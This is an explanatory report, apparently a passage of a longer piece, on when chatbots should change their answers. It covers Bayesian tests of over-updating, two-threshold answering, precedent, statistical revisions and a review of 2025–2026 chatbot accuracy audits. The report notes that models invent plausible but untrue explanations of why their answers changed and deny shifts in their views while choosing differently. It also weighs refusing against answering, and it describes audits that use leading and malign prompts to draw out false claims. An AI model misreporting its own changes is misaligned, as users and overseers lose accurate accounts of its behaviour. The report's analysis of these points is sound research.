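Uncertainty starts at 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and falls to 0.182 on average. This drop of 0.028 equals the average movement. A negative result raises uncertainty, because it brings the probability closer to one half, so the drop and the movement are equal only on average.

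Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain breaks this rule. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20 percent more than they should have. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once the economists had removed very rapid price changes.

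An evaluator could do the same with a chatbot, without knowing the right answers, by asking it every week for the probability of several hundred dated claims. Extreme swings can be revealing even on a single claim. A chatbot that starts at 0.5, moves to 0.9, and then swings four times between 0.9 and 0.1 has a total movement of 2.72. A Bayesian who started at 0.5 would exceed 2.69 less than 5 percent of the time. Smaller fluctuations require far more data. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to apply the test to a collection of claims only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take more than 100 updates the size of the one in the migraine example. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes a related test for forecasts of a number, such as next year's inflation rate, which also needs only the revisions.

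Chance is a bigger problem for chatbots than for people. Random error adds twice its variance to every squared change. If a chatbot's replies scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone adds 0.02 per step, nearly as much as the real evidence in the example. Asking 25 times and averaging the replies would cut this to 0.0008. Akke and colleagues instead estimated the error and subtracted it. They checked the method on a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, which wrongly appeared to overreact before the correction but not after it. The language models still overreacted after the correction. A user who asks only once gets the random variation as part of the answer, so an evaluator should report it as well as remove it.

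The test detects drift better than stale answers. A chatbot that gave a probability of 0.70 every week would show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it would pass even if the evidence had settled the question. Adding the correct answer, once known, to the end of each series reveals many of these cases. The test also cannot detect a mistaken change from exactly 0.5.

### Why yes-or-no answers flip

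Many users want a yes-or-no answer. If a chatbot says "yes" whenever the probability is at least 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it unchanged.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, have the same difficulty. Löffler (2002) explains in *Avoiding the Rating Bounce* that a borrower who crosses the boundary between two grades has usually crossed it only slightly, so another small change can easily move the borrower back. In his simulations, consecutive grade changes went in opposite directions more than twice as often as in the same direction.

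The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to state how confident it is. Moving from "about 55 percent" to "about 48 percent" makes it clear that the change is small, and Löffler likewise suggests that agencies consider a continuous scale. But He and colleagues note that language models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their reliability, and a precise number may make an answer look more accurate than it is. Words such as "probably" also have boundaries, but a change from "probably" to "perhaps" is less misleading than one from "yes" to "no". On a settled question, the chatbot can still give a plain answer such as "no".

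Another remedy is to set separate thresholds for switching to "yes" and switching back to "no". In the following example, a chatbot with one threshold switches at 0.50, while a chatbot with two thresholds switches to "yes" only at 0.60 or above and back to "no" only at 0.40 or below.

| Month | Probability | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.45 | No | No |
| February | 0.55 | Yes | No |
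| March | 0.48 | No | No |
| April | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| May | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| June | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| July | 0.38 | No | No |

The number of changes falls from four to two. But the chatbot with two thresholds says "no" in February and "yes" in May, although the probability is 0.55 in both months, because its answer depends on its earlier answers as well as on the evidence. A newly trained model also has no record of its predecessor's answers, so the developer would have to keep that record and supply it.

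Rating agencies do something similar. Moody's has said that it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon. Löffler simulated a rule that allowed a change only if the chance of reversing it within six months was at most 20 percent. The share of ratings that were unchanged a year later rose from 35 to 56 percent, but the ratings became slower to reflect bad news. By the month before a downgrade, the typical borrower's risk of default had reached 0.98 percent, compared with 0.69 percent without the rule. The risk was lower, at 0.90 percent, when borrowers were checked only twice a year and the rule was not used. The rule also made successive changes tend to go in the same direction, a foreseeable trend that a good forecaster avoids.

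Thresholds for changing an answer can reasonably differ when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List of threatened species. Under its *Red List Guidelines* (2025), assessors move a species to a higher threat category without delay, but to a lower one only after it has not met the higher category's criteria for five years. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) gives the example of the woylie, a small Australian marsupial. Conservationists lowered its threat category in 1996, its population soon fell by 90 percent, and by 2008 they had listed it as critically endangered.

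A chatbot could warn about a drug combination after the first credible report of danger and remove the warning only after good studies had found none. If it does, it should tell users that the warning is a precaution, since the combination might be more likely to be safe than dangerous.

### What users gain from stable answers and from updated ones

Users get equal treatment when answers are stable. If two tenants ask on different days whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the law has not changed, they should not get opposite answers, which could cost one of them money. Stability also lets people check each other's work. A journalist who quotes a chatbot's answer, or a teacher who builds a lesson on it, needs others to be able to get the same answer.

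Stable answers also make outside pressure easier to spot. If a chatbot's answers often change for no reason, a change made under pressure from a government, an advertiser or a persistent user will look like all the others.

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), which describes how long conversations and reading shift models' stated views, raises the question of whether any change of belief undermines trust. It should not, since a doctor who changed her advice on peanuts after the trial deserved more trust than one who did not. But a chatbot's users are usually worse off than her patients, because they cannot ask the old version why the new one disagrees with it.

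The strongest reason to update answers is that some are wrong, and the longer a wrong answer stays in place, the more people act on it. Even correct answers have to be updated when the facts change.

Fixed answers would also preserve what a company's staff thought reasonable when they post-trained the model. If a developer had fixed its chatbot's answers about assisted dying in 2026, people might still be hearing that year's view decades later, after public debate had moved on. A paper by He and colleagues describes a related risk, in which models learn from human writing, people pick up beliefs from the models, and false beliefs become locked in.

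On most questions of fact, these arguments do not conflict. Equal treatment, checking and resistance to pressure are reasons not to change an answer arbitrarily, but none of them supports repeating advice that a trial has overturned. The arguments conflict more on questions of value, because there is often no new evidence to justify a change, yet nobody wants the first answer to stand forever.

### Whether two versions may disagree about the same evidence

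A new version of a chatbot may give a different answer from the old one even when the evidence is the same. Philosophers disagree about whether both answers could be reasonable. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim, whether that is belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes allows more than one.

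The philosophers Titelbaum and Kopec point out that two leading defenders of uniqueness, Richard Feldman and Roger White, define it differently. Feldman holds that evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, and possibly none, while White holds that it justifies exactly one. At the other extreme, Willard-Kyle (2016) argues in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* that two people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally reach contradictory beliefs.

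In the migraine example, suppose the old version of a chatbot starts with a probability of 0.70 and the new one with 0.50. After a positive trial, Bayes' rule raises these to 0.875 and 0.75. Both versions have updated correctly, but they still disagree because their starting probabilities differed. A defender of uniqueness would say that at most one of those starting probabilities was reasonable, while a permissivist could accept both.

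Many defenders of uniqueness worry that if the evidence allows both answers, the choice between them must be arbitrary. A chatbot's answer, for example, might depend on which contractors happened to rate its practice replies. *Plausible Permissivism* argues that this worry, like the other usual motives for uniqueness, either misunderstands permissivism or assumes what it is meant to prove. A permissivist can say that people have different standards, for example about how much a theory's simplicity counts in its favour, and that evidence and standards together determine the answer. This is a good defence of two scientists who have thought about their standards, but a weak one of a chatbot whose standards shifted as a side effect of training it to write shorter replies.

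Permissivism also matters less as evidence accumulates. After five independent positive trials like the first, the two versions would give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.996, so permissivism doesn't justify changing answers to settled questions. On open questions, it can explain why one company's chatbot reasonably disagrees with another's. But a company sells successive versions under one name, and a user who sees the probability fall from 0.875 to 0.75 will naturally assume that researchers have found something. The developer should either keep the old starting point or tell users that it has changed. Where both starting points are defensible, the chatbot could also give the range of probabilities.

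### How courts and statistical offices manage change

Courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries follow precedent. Lower courts must apply the decisions of higher ones, and a country's highest court usually follows its own past rulings even when the current judges would have decided differently. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters settling a legal rule is more important than settling it correctly. People rely on past rulings when they sign contracts and plan their lives, and they expect a court to treat like cases alike.

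The highest courts can still overrule their own decisions. In 1954 the US Supreme Court rejected racial segregation in public schools, abandoning the "separate but equal" doctrine it had accepted in 1896. In 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, announced that it would depart from its earlier decisions when that seemed right. Judges who overrule a precedent normally give their reasons in writing, for example that the old rule has proved unworkable or that the facts behind it have changed.

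Precedent is a poor model for factual answers because a chatbot's earlier answer about peanuts doesn't make that answer true, whereas a court's ruling helps determine what the law is. Precedent is a better model for matters that evidence can't decide, such as whether a chatbot should name a candidate for an undecided voter or what it should call a disputed territory. On these matters, treating users alike is a good reason to keep the existing practice until the developer can give a reason for a new one. But following precedent can also preserve an injustice for a long time, as it did for the 58 years between the two segregation rulings.

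Statistical offices, by contrast, expect to revise their figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of economic growth about 30 days after each quarter ends, and revises it at about 60 and 90 days, every autumn, and about every five years. Waiting for complete data would take years, because some of the data come from a census held only once every five years. According to BEA (2026), the estimates for 2000 to 2024 changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third versions, so a first estimate of 2 percent growth might become 1.5 or 2.5 percent. The average revision has more than halved since the early 2010s.

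Users can plan for these changes because the offices describe them in advance. Istat, Italy's statistical office, labels each figure preliminary, provisional or final. Eurostat, the European Union's office, distinguishes between routine revisions, major revisions, which it announces beforehand, and unscheduled revisions, which often correct errors. Statistics Norway's *Prinsipper for revisjon i SSB* states that users should know why a figure is changing and by how much, and that the office should explain any unusually large change. The European code of practice, quoted in the *Guiding Principles* of Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, requires offices to correct errors as early as possible and to publicise them.

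Offices also check their revisions for predictable patterns. If first estimates of growth were usually too low, an office could improve them by adding the average error. In September 2026, BEA's *Latest Articles* reported a study that found revisions to the agency's state personal income figures came from new data and showed no systematic bias.

Chatbots could easily borrow the labels. A few hours after an earthquake, a chatbot might call the death toll preliminary and say that it will probably rise. That toll counts only the deaths confirmed so far, so expecting it to rise is not a forecasting error. If the chatbot estimated the final toll itself, it should already include the expected rise in its estimate.

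### A stated reason for every change

One proposal is modeled on courts, which give written reasons for their decisions, and statistical offices, which publish their revisions. A chatbot could change an answer only for a reason it can state, and the company would keep a public record of the changes.

The developer, who has both versions of the model, would have to compare them to find the reason for a changed answer. The chatbot alone could not give that reason, because a model has no reliable access to how its training changed. If a user asks why its answer is different, it will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true. AIhub reports that models can deny any change in their views while making different choices.

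The rule also could not cover every reply, because chatbots write too many, in varied wording, and some differences are due to chance. A workable rule would use a fixed list of perhaps several thousand questions. Before each release, the developer would put every question to the old and new versions of the chatbot many times, and publish an entry for each question where the balance of answers had clearly shifted. Anthropic already publishes dated system prompts, which show when some of its instructions changed but not which answers changed as a result.

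The Red List provides a model for the entries. IUCN requires assessors to give one reason from a standard list whenever a species changes category, and most of the reasons have close equivalents for chatbots:

| Reason | Red List term | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Genuine change | A new pope takes office |
| New evidence appeared | New information | The 2015 trial changes advice on peanuts |
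| The standard changed | Criteria revision | "No link" now requires ruling out every possible effect |
| A definition changed | Taxonomy | Pluto stops counting as a planet in 2006 |
| The old answer was a mistake | Incorrect data, or misinterpretation of the criteria | A retrained model stops giving a wrong date |

Separating these reasons matters because a company can nearly always give some reason for a change. The CDC gave one when it changed its page on vaccines and autism in 2025. In a record like this one, it would have had to enter "the standard changed" instead of "new evidence appeared", and readers could then have asked why it applied the new standard to vaccines.

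IUCN also has a rule for changes with more than one cause. Suppose assessors thought a species had 150 individuals and now count 400, which is enough to move it to a lower threat category. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and biologists found another 50, the growth alone was enough, so assessors record a genuine change. If the known population grew only to 200 and biologists found another 200, they record new information.

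A developer could apply this rule by giving the new evidence to the old version of the chatbot. If the old version gives the new answer, the evidence is enough to explain the change. If it does not, the developer should suspect that the retraining caused the change, although the old version may have failed to use the evidence properly.

Some changes would remain unexplained, and blocking a release over each one would be impractical. It would also favor the old answer, which could itself have been an accident of training. Under a reasonable rule, the developer would delay a release if an answer to a settled question moved away from the accepted one without explanation. On contested questions, the developer could instead publish the change, mark it as unexplained and investigate. Corrections should go through at once, as they do under IUCN's rules.

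Companies would also have a reason to keep answers to the published questions stable while letting other answers drift. Outside researchers could guard against this by keeping a second list of questions private and comparing how answers to the two lists change.

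## Audits of how often chatbots get facts wrong

Whether a chatbot should keep an answer depends first on whether the answer is right. Auditors check this by asking several chatbots the same questions and comparing the replies with documented facts. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of faulty replies ranges from under 5 percent to 90 percent, mostly because the auditors chose different questions and counted different things as faults.

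### Everyday questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits with human judges, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from real searches, and the organisers chose them without considering difficulty. The broadcasters collected answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

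The journalists checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions missing from the cited source. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31 percent, inaccuracies 20 percent and missing context 14 percent. Perplexity, for example, wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, though the law neither bans nor permits it. Some other answers were out of date and still named Francis as pope.

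Gemini had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot, because 72 percent of its answers had missing, wrong or irrelevant sources. It did best on general factual accuracy. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of its 675 answers (14 percent), compared with 135 of 678 (20 percent) for ChatGPT. But Gemini misquoted people more often, and when the journalists also counted quotations, all four chatbots had accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers.

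Only the BBC had taken part in an earlier round, in December 2024. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent. These figures come from a few hundred answers per round. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences.

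Newer models did much better on narrower questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 25 questions for each of six BBC services from that day's articles, 2,100 in all. Every question asked for a specific detail, such as which city would host the next round of peace talks, and had five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0.

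Real users do not give chatbots five options to choose from. When the researchers removed the options on one later day, the best systems' accuracy fell 11 to 13 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its tiny lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

A third audit, which looked at longer answers, got a worse result. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and published the results in May 2026. It graded the 12,542 answers with an AI judge, which it had adjusted until the judge agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30 percent of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent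 for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that the error rate on elections was nearly 36 percent overall and nearly 52 percent for Grok.

Counting answers with "at least one error" makes chatbots that give longer, more detailed answers look worse, even if their individual statements are just as accurate. Suppose each factual statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 statements has about a 10 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 has a 33 percent chance. The measure also counts minor and serious errors equally. Some of the errors Forum AI found were share prices that were off by a few dollars. Others were more serious, such as Gemini's claim that Arkansas health insurance premiums rose 65 to 67 percent, when the average rise was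 about 22 percent.

### Questions built on false claims

Some auditors start from claims known to be false. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and supplies data to AI developers, picks ten such claims for each audit and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. A "malign" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, for instance by requesting a news story that presents the claim as fact. Analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

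According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims they were tested on in 35 percent of their answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The Decoder gives the two lowest rates as 10 percent for Claude and 16.67 percent for Gemini. Each chatbot gave 30 answers, so the difference between these two was only two answers.

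NewsGuard's monthly figures vary widely. NewsGuard (2025) found false claims in 28 percent of chatbot answers in June 2025. The rate was 20 percent in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35 percent in August. It was 28 percent again in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within one summer. Each audit tested a different set of only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result considerably. A comparison of August 2024 with August 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

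In August 2026, NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a gentler test designed with NewsGuard that left out malign prompts. NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

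NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. For this comparison, it counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a first page of search results only if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, even though this rule favours search engines, because a page passes if it has one sound link, even if the user clicks on another. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of theirs. Far more people see these summaries than use chatbots for news, so the summaries' failures probably matter more.

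Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on the claims it checks in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, a reporter asks ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asks again after publication. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Most concerned pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

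All three corrected themselves after the fact check appeared. In other cases the error remained, and in one case Grok corrected a false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 39 errors.

### Refusing to answer or risking an error

In NewsGuard's audits, the share of news questions that chatbots did not answer fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, as developers gave chatbots web search and made them more willing to answer. NewsGuard calls the accompanying rise in false claims a "structural tradeoff". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that the same two changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

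| NewsGuard audit | Debunked | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Between the two Augusts, the share of correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and the share of false ones by 17. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the headline figure.

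Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a debunk earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a false answer loses *k* points. Per 100 questions, the chatbots of August 2024 would score 51 − 18*k* and those of August 2025 would score 65 − 35*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is about 0.82. If a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, the more cautious chatbots of 2024 score higher.

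Under the same scoring, a chatbot with probability *p* of being right should answer a question only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer about a drug dose does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should be more than 80 percent sure before it answers. The threshold would be much lower for a question about a football score, where an error does little harm. EBU cites OpenAI researchers' suggestion that models guess too often because the usual tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test *k* is zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

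Refusing to answer can also fail users. Copilot declined to discuss the Frosta case, one of Norway's biggest recent news stories, in which prosecutors accused a village doctor of abusing patients. The July 2025 figures also show that chatbots can refuse less often without making many more errors, although that month's claims may have been easier. Chatbots can also tell users what isn't known. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation, where a good reporter would have made clear the limits of what anyone knew.

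### Are chatbots less accurate on contested topics?

A contested question has no agreed answer, so an auditor can check only the factual statements in a chatbot's reply. Most of the evidence about chatbots' accuracy on such questions therefore concerns politically disputed facts.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, provides the most direct comparison. In June 2026, the researchers tested six chatbots on elections in ten US states. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions based on disputed claims, such as that noncitizens vote in large numbers or that someone has tampered with the voter rolls.

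In English, 29 percent of the answers to the ordinary questions were inadequate. In 16 percent, the core answer was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Another 12 percent were outdated or wrong, including two answers in which Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. On the disputed claims, no chatbot endorsed the false claim in more than 4 percent of its answers, although Muse Spark took no clear position in 22 percent and Gemini in 18 percent.

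The chatbots scored worse on ordinary procedural rules than on famous controversies, but the two sets of answers were graded differently. Seven analysts checked the answers about procedural rules for omissions, while a language model graded the answers about controversies mainly on whether they refuted the claim. An answer that rejected a conspiracy theory but got a detail of state law wrong would have counted as a success.

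Chatbots also often answer medical questions poorly. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, and two experts per subject rated the 250 answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, which covers the study published in BMJ Open, reports that the experts judged 30 percent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines, easily the most politically disputed of the subjects tested. On a standardised scale where lower is better, vaccines scored −2.57, cancer −2.12, stem cells +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35.

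In a smaller study, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, four chatbots gave no incorrect information about the HPV vaccine, though several left things out.

EBU's results for individual questions are more mixed. The table gives the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing.

| Question | Share | Kind of question |
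|---|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% | Fast-changing, and partly a matter of interpretation |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% | Recent fact with a repeatedly revised figure |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% | Contested, since it turns on what "dictator" means |
| Is climate change getting better? | 38% | Settled but politically disputed |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% | Settled |
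| Why does Trump want to buy Greenland? | 16% | Politically charged, but the story had changed little |
| How many countries will host the 2026 World Cup? | 9% | Settled |

Chatbots did badly on the question about Orbán, but they also did badly on the one about the earthquake, where nobody takes sides. The faults also differ in kind, since an answer about Orbán could fail for presenting an opinion as a fact or leaving out a perspective, even if every date and name was correct.

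In Forum AI's audit, 36 percent of answers on elections contained errors, compared with 30 percent of answers overall. This gap is small given that the judge disagreed with the experts 14 percent of the time. Election questions also tend to be about recent events, which may explain some of the difference.

Political dispute alone does not appear to make chatbots less accurate. They do better on some of the best-known disputed facts than on obscure, undisputed ones. It is still unclear whether they make more factual errors when informed people disagree, because none of these audits compared contested and settled questions that were equally recent, detailed and well documented.

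### What makes a question hard

Several of the audits did vary one other factor at a time, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes.

Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70 percent of chatbot errors to retrieval, meaning the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right page, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages, although the chatbots wrote fluent Hindi. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details.

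De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their ordinary election questions in Spanish. The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71 to 55 percent, although the law was the same. The chatbots refuted the disputed claims about equally well in both languages.

Propagandists exploit subjects that few reliable pages cover. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes a false story that the German chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 as a "doomsday plane". Le Chat confirmed the story and cited a fake news site whose owners had registered its address one day before publishing it. For vaccines, by contrast, decades of research and many published rebuttals are easy to find.

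Many sources cover nutrition, but they conflict, and the right advice often depends on the person. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, notes that recommendations can vary with pregnancy, illness, local diets and whether a country fortifies its food.

Chatbots make more errors about recent events mainly because reliable sources may not have covered them yet. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI's audit found an error rate of 26 percent on "evergreen" prompts and 44 percent on breaking news. However, the best systems Suzgun and colleagues tested correctly answered more than 90 percent of questions about events only hours old, because the BBC had already published the answers on pages that search tools index well. Without web search, accuracy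 fell to between 51 and 61 percent. But a false rumour about the same day's events may spread for hours before any reliable outlet examines it, and NewsGuard and Full Fact both choose their questions from those hours.

Leading prompts can make chatbots much less accurate. In April 2026, Blachez tested Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran, using NewsGuard's three prompt styles. In English, Le Chat repeated one claim in reply to innocent prompts, six in reply to leading prompts and eight in reply to malign ones. In French, the figures were one, seven and nine. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in questions about real news events, as a user with a hazy memory might. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on the correct versions scored 19 to 70 percent on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64 percent of the time.

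De la Fuente and colleagues also used leading prompts, but the chatbots seldom endorsed the claims about noncitizen voting and rigged machines. This is likely because fact-checkers had been rebutting those claims for years, whereas Blachez's claims were about a month old. A false premise probably misleads a chatbot most when the chatbot can find little to contradict it.

In the medical study, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were to open-ended prompts, many of which asked for a list. Closed questions often had a single correct answer, which gave the chatbots fewer chances to make mistakes.

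### Why the headline rates differ, and how the companies replied

The audits asked different questions of different systems, and their best-known figures count different things.

| Audit | Systems tested | Date of answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open study, in CIDRAP | Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok | February 2025 | 50% problematic |
| EBU | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot, Perplexity | May–June 2025 | 45% with a significant problem of any kind |
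| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 | August 2025 | 35% repeated a false claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | February 2026 | 4% to 31% wrong, by model |
| Full Fact | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | From February 2026 | 39 errors |
| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Published May 2026 | 90% of election answers flawed |
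| de la Fuente and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | June 2026 | 29% incomplete, outdated or wrong |
| NPR | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | July 2026 | About 25% not debunked |

Forum AI's 90 percent includes answers with a partisan slant and answers that cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if every fact in them was right. EBU's 45 percent includes problems with sourcing, context and opinion, and falls to 20 percent without them. NewsGuard's figure is an average over three kinds of prompt, one of which imitates a propagandist. The medical researchers also wrote their prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledged that this may have overstated the problem.

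NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of hostile prompts because some real users have an agenda. That is a good reason to test them, but an average that weights each prompt style equally does not estimate what an ordinary user will see. For someone who asks neutrally, Le Chat's rate of one in ten is more relevant than its overall rate of 50 percent.

Chatbots' rankings also change from one audit to the next. ChatGPT had the fewest errors in Forum AI's audit and the most complete answers in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, but GPT-5 came fifth of six on the BBC questions. Claude was the best of ten at resisting the false claims in NewsGuard's audit, but third of four on factual errors in Forum AI's.

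The older results are for systems that most people no longer use. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's free default by October 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models than any in the table. The products have kept their names, so a reader can easily mistake a result about last year's ChatGPT for one about today's.

Companies have objected most often that auditors tested the wrong product. Full Fact tested its models through the API, as did de la Fuente and colleagues for five of their six, so the consumer apps' system prompts and filters may not have applied. OpenAI told Full Fact that its method did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. The use of links matters because the test was made up largely of pictures, and a model that cannot open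 a link may be guessing what the picture shows.

Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The criticism is fair for the two 2.5 models, but the newer 3.1 Pro made several of the errors too. The retest is less convincing because Full Fact's own articles were online by then for Gemini to find, so it does not show how the website would have answered while each claim was spreading. EBU and NPR did test consumer products, and they also found many errors.

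Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that some answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links. Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's study, and neither xAI nor Mistral answered the auditors who had criticised their chatbots. Microsoft stopped Bing from showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent it. That prevents those errors, but it would also raise Bing's score if NPR repeated the questions, without making Bing more reliable on new false stories.

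## What repeated questioning of deployed chatbots shows

An audit records how chatbots answered at one time, so researchers have to ask the same questions again later to find out whether the answers change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, little better than chance, while the older GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but did better on questions that require combining several facts. Metaxa and Engler think findings like these helped prompt companies to start noting changes to their models.

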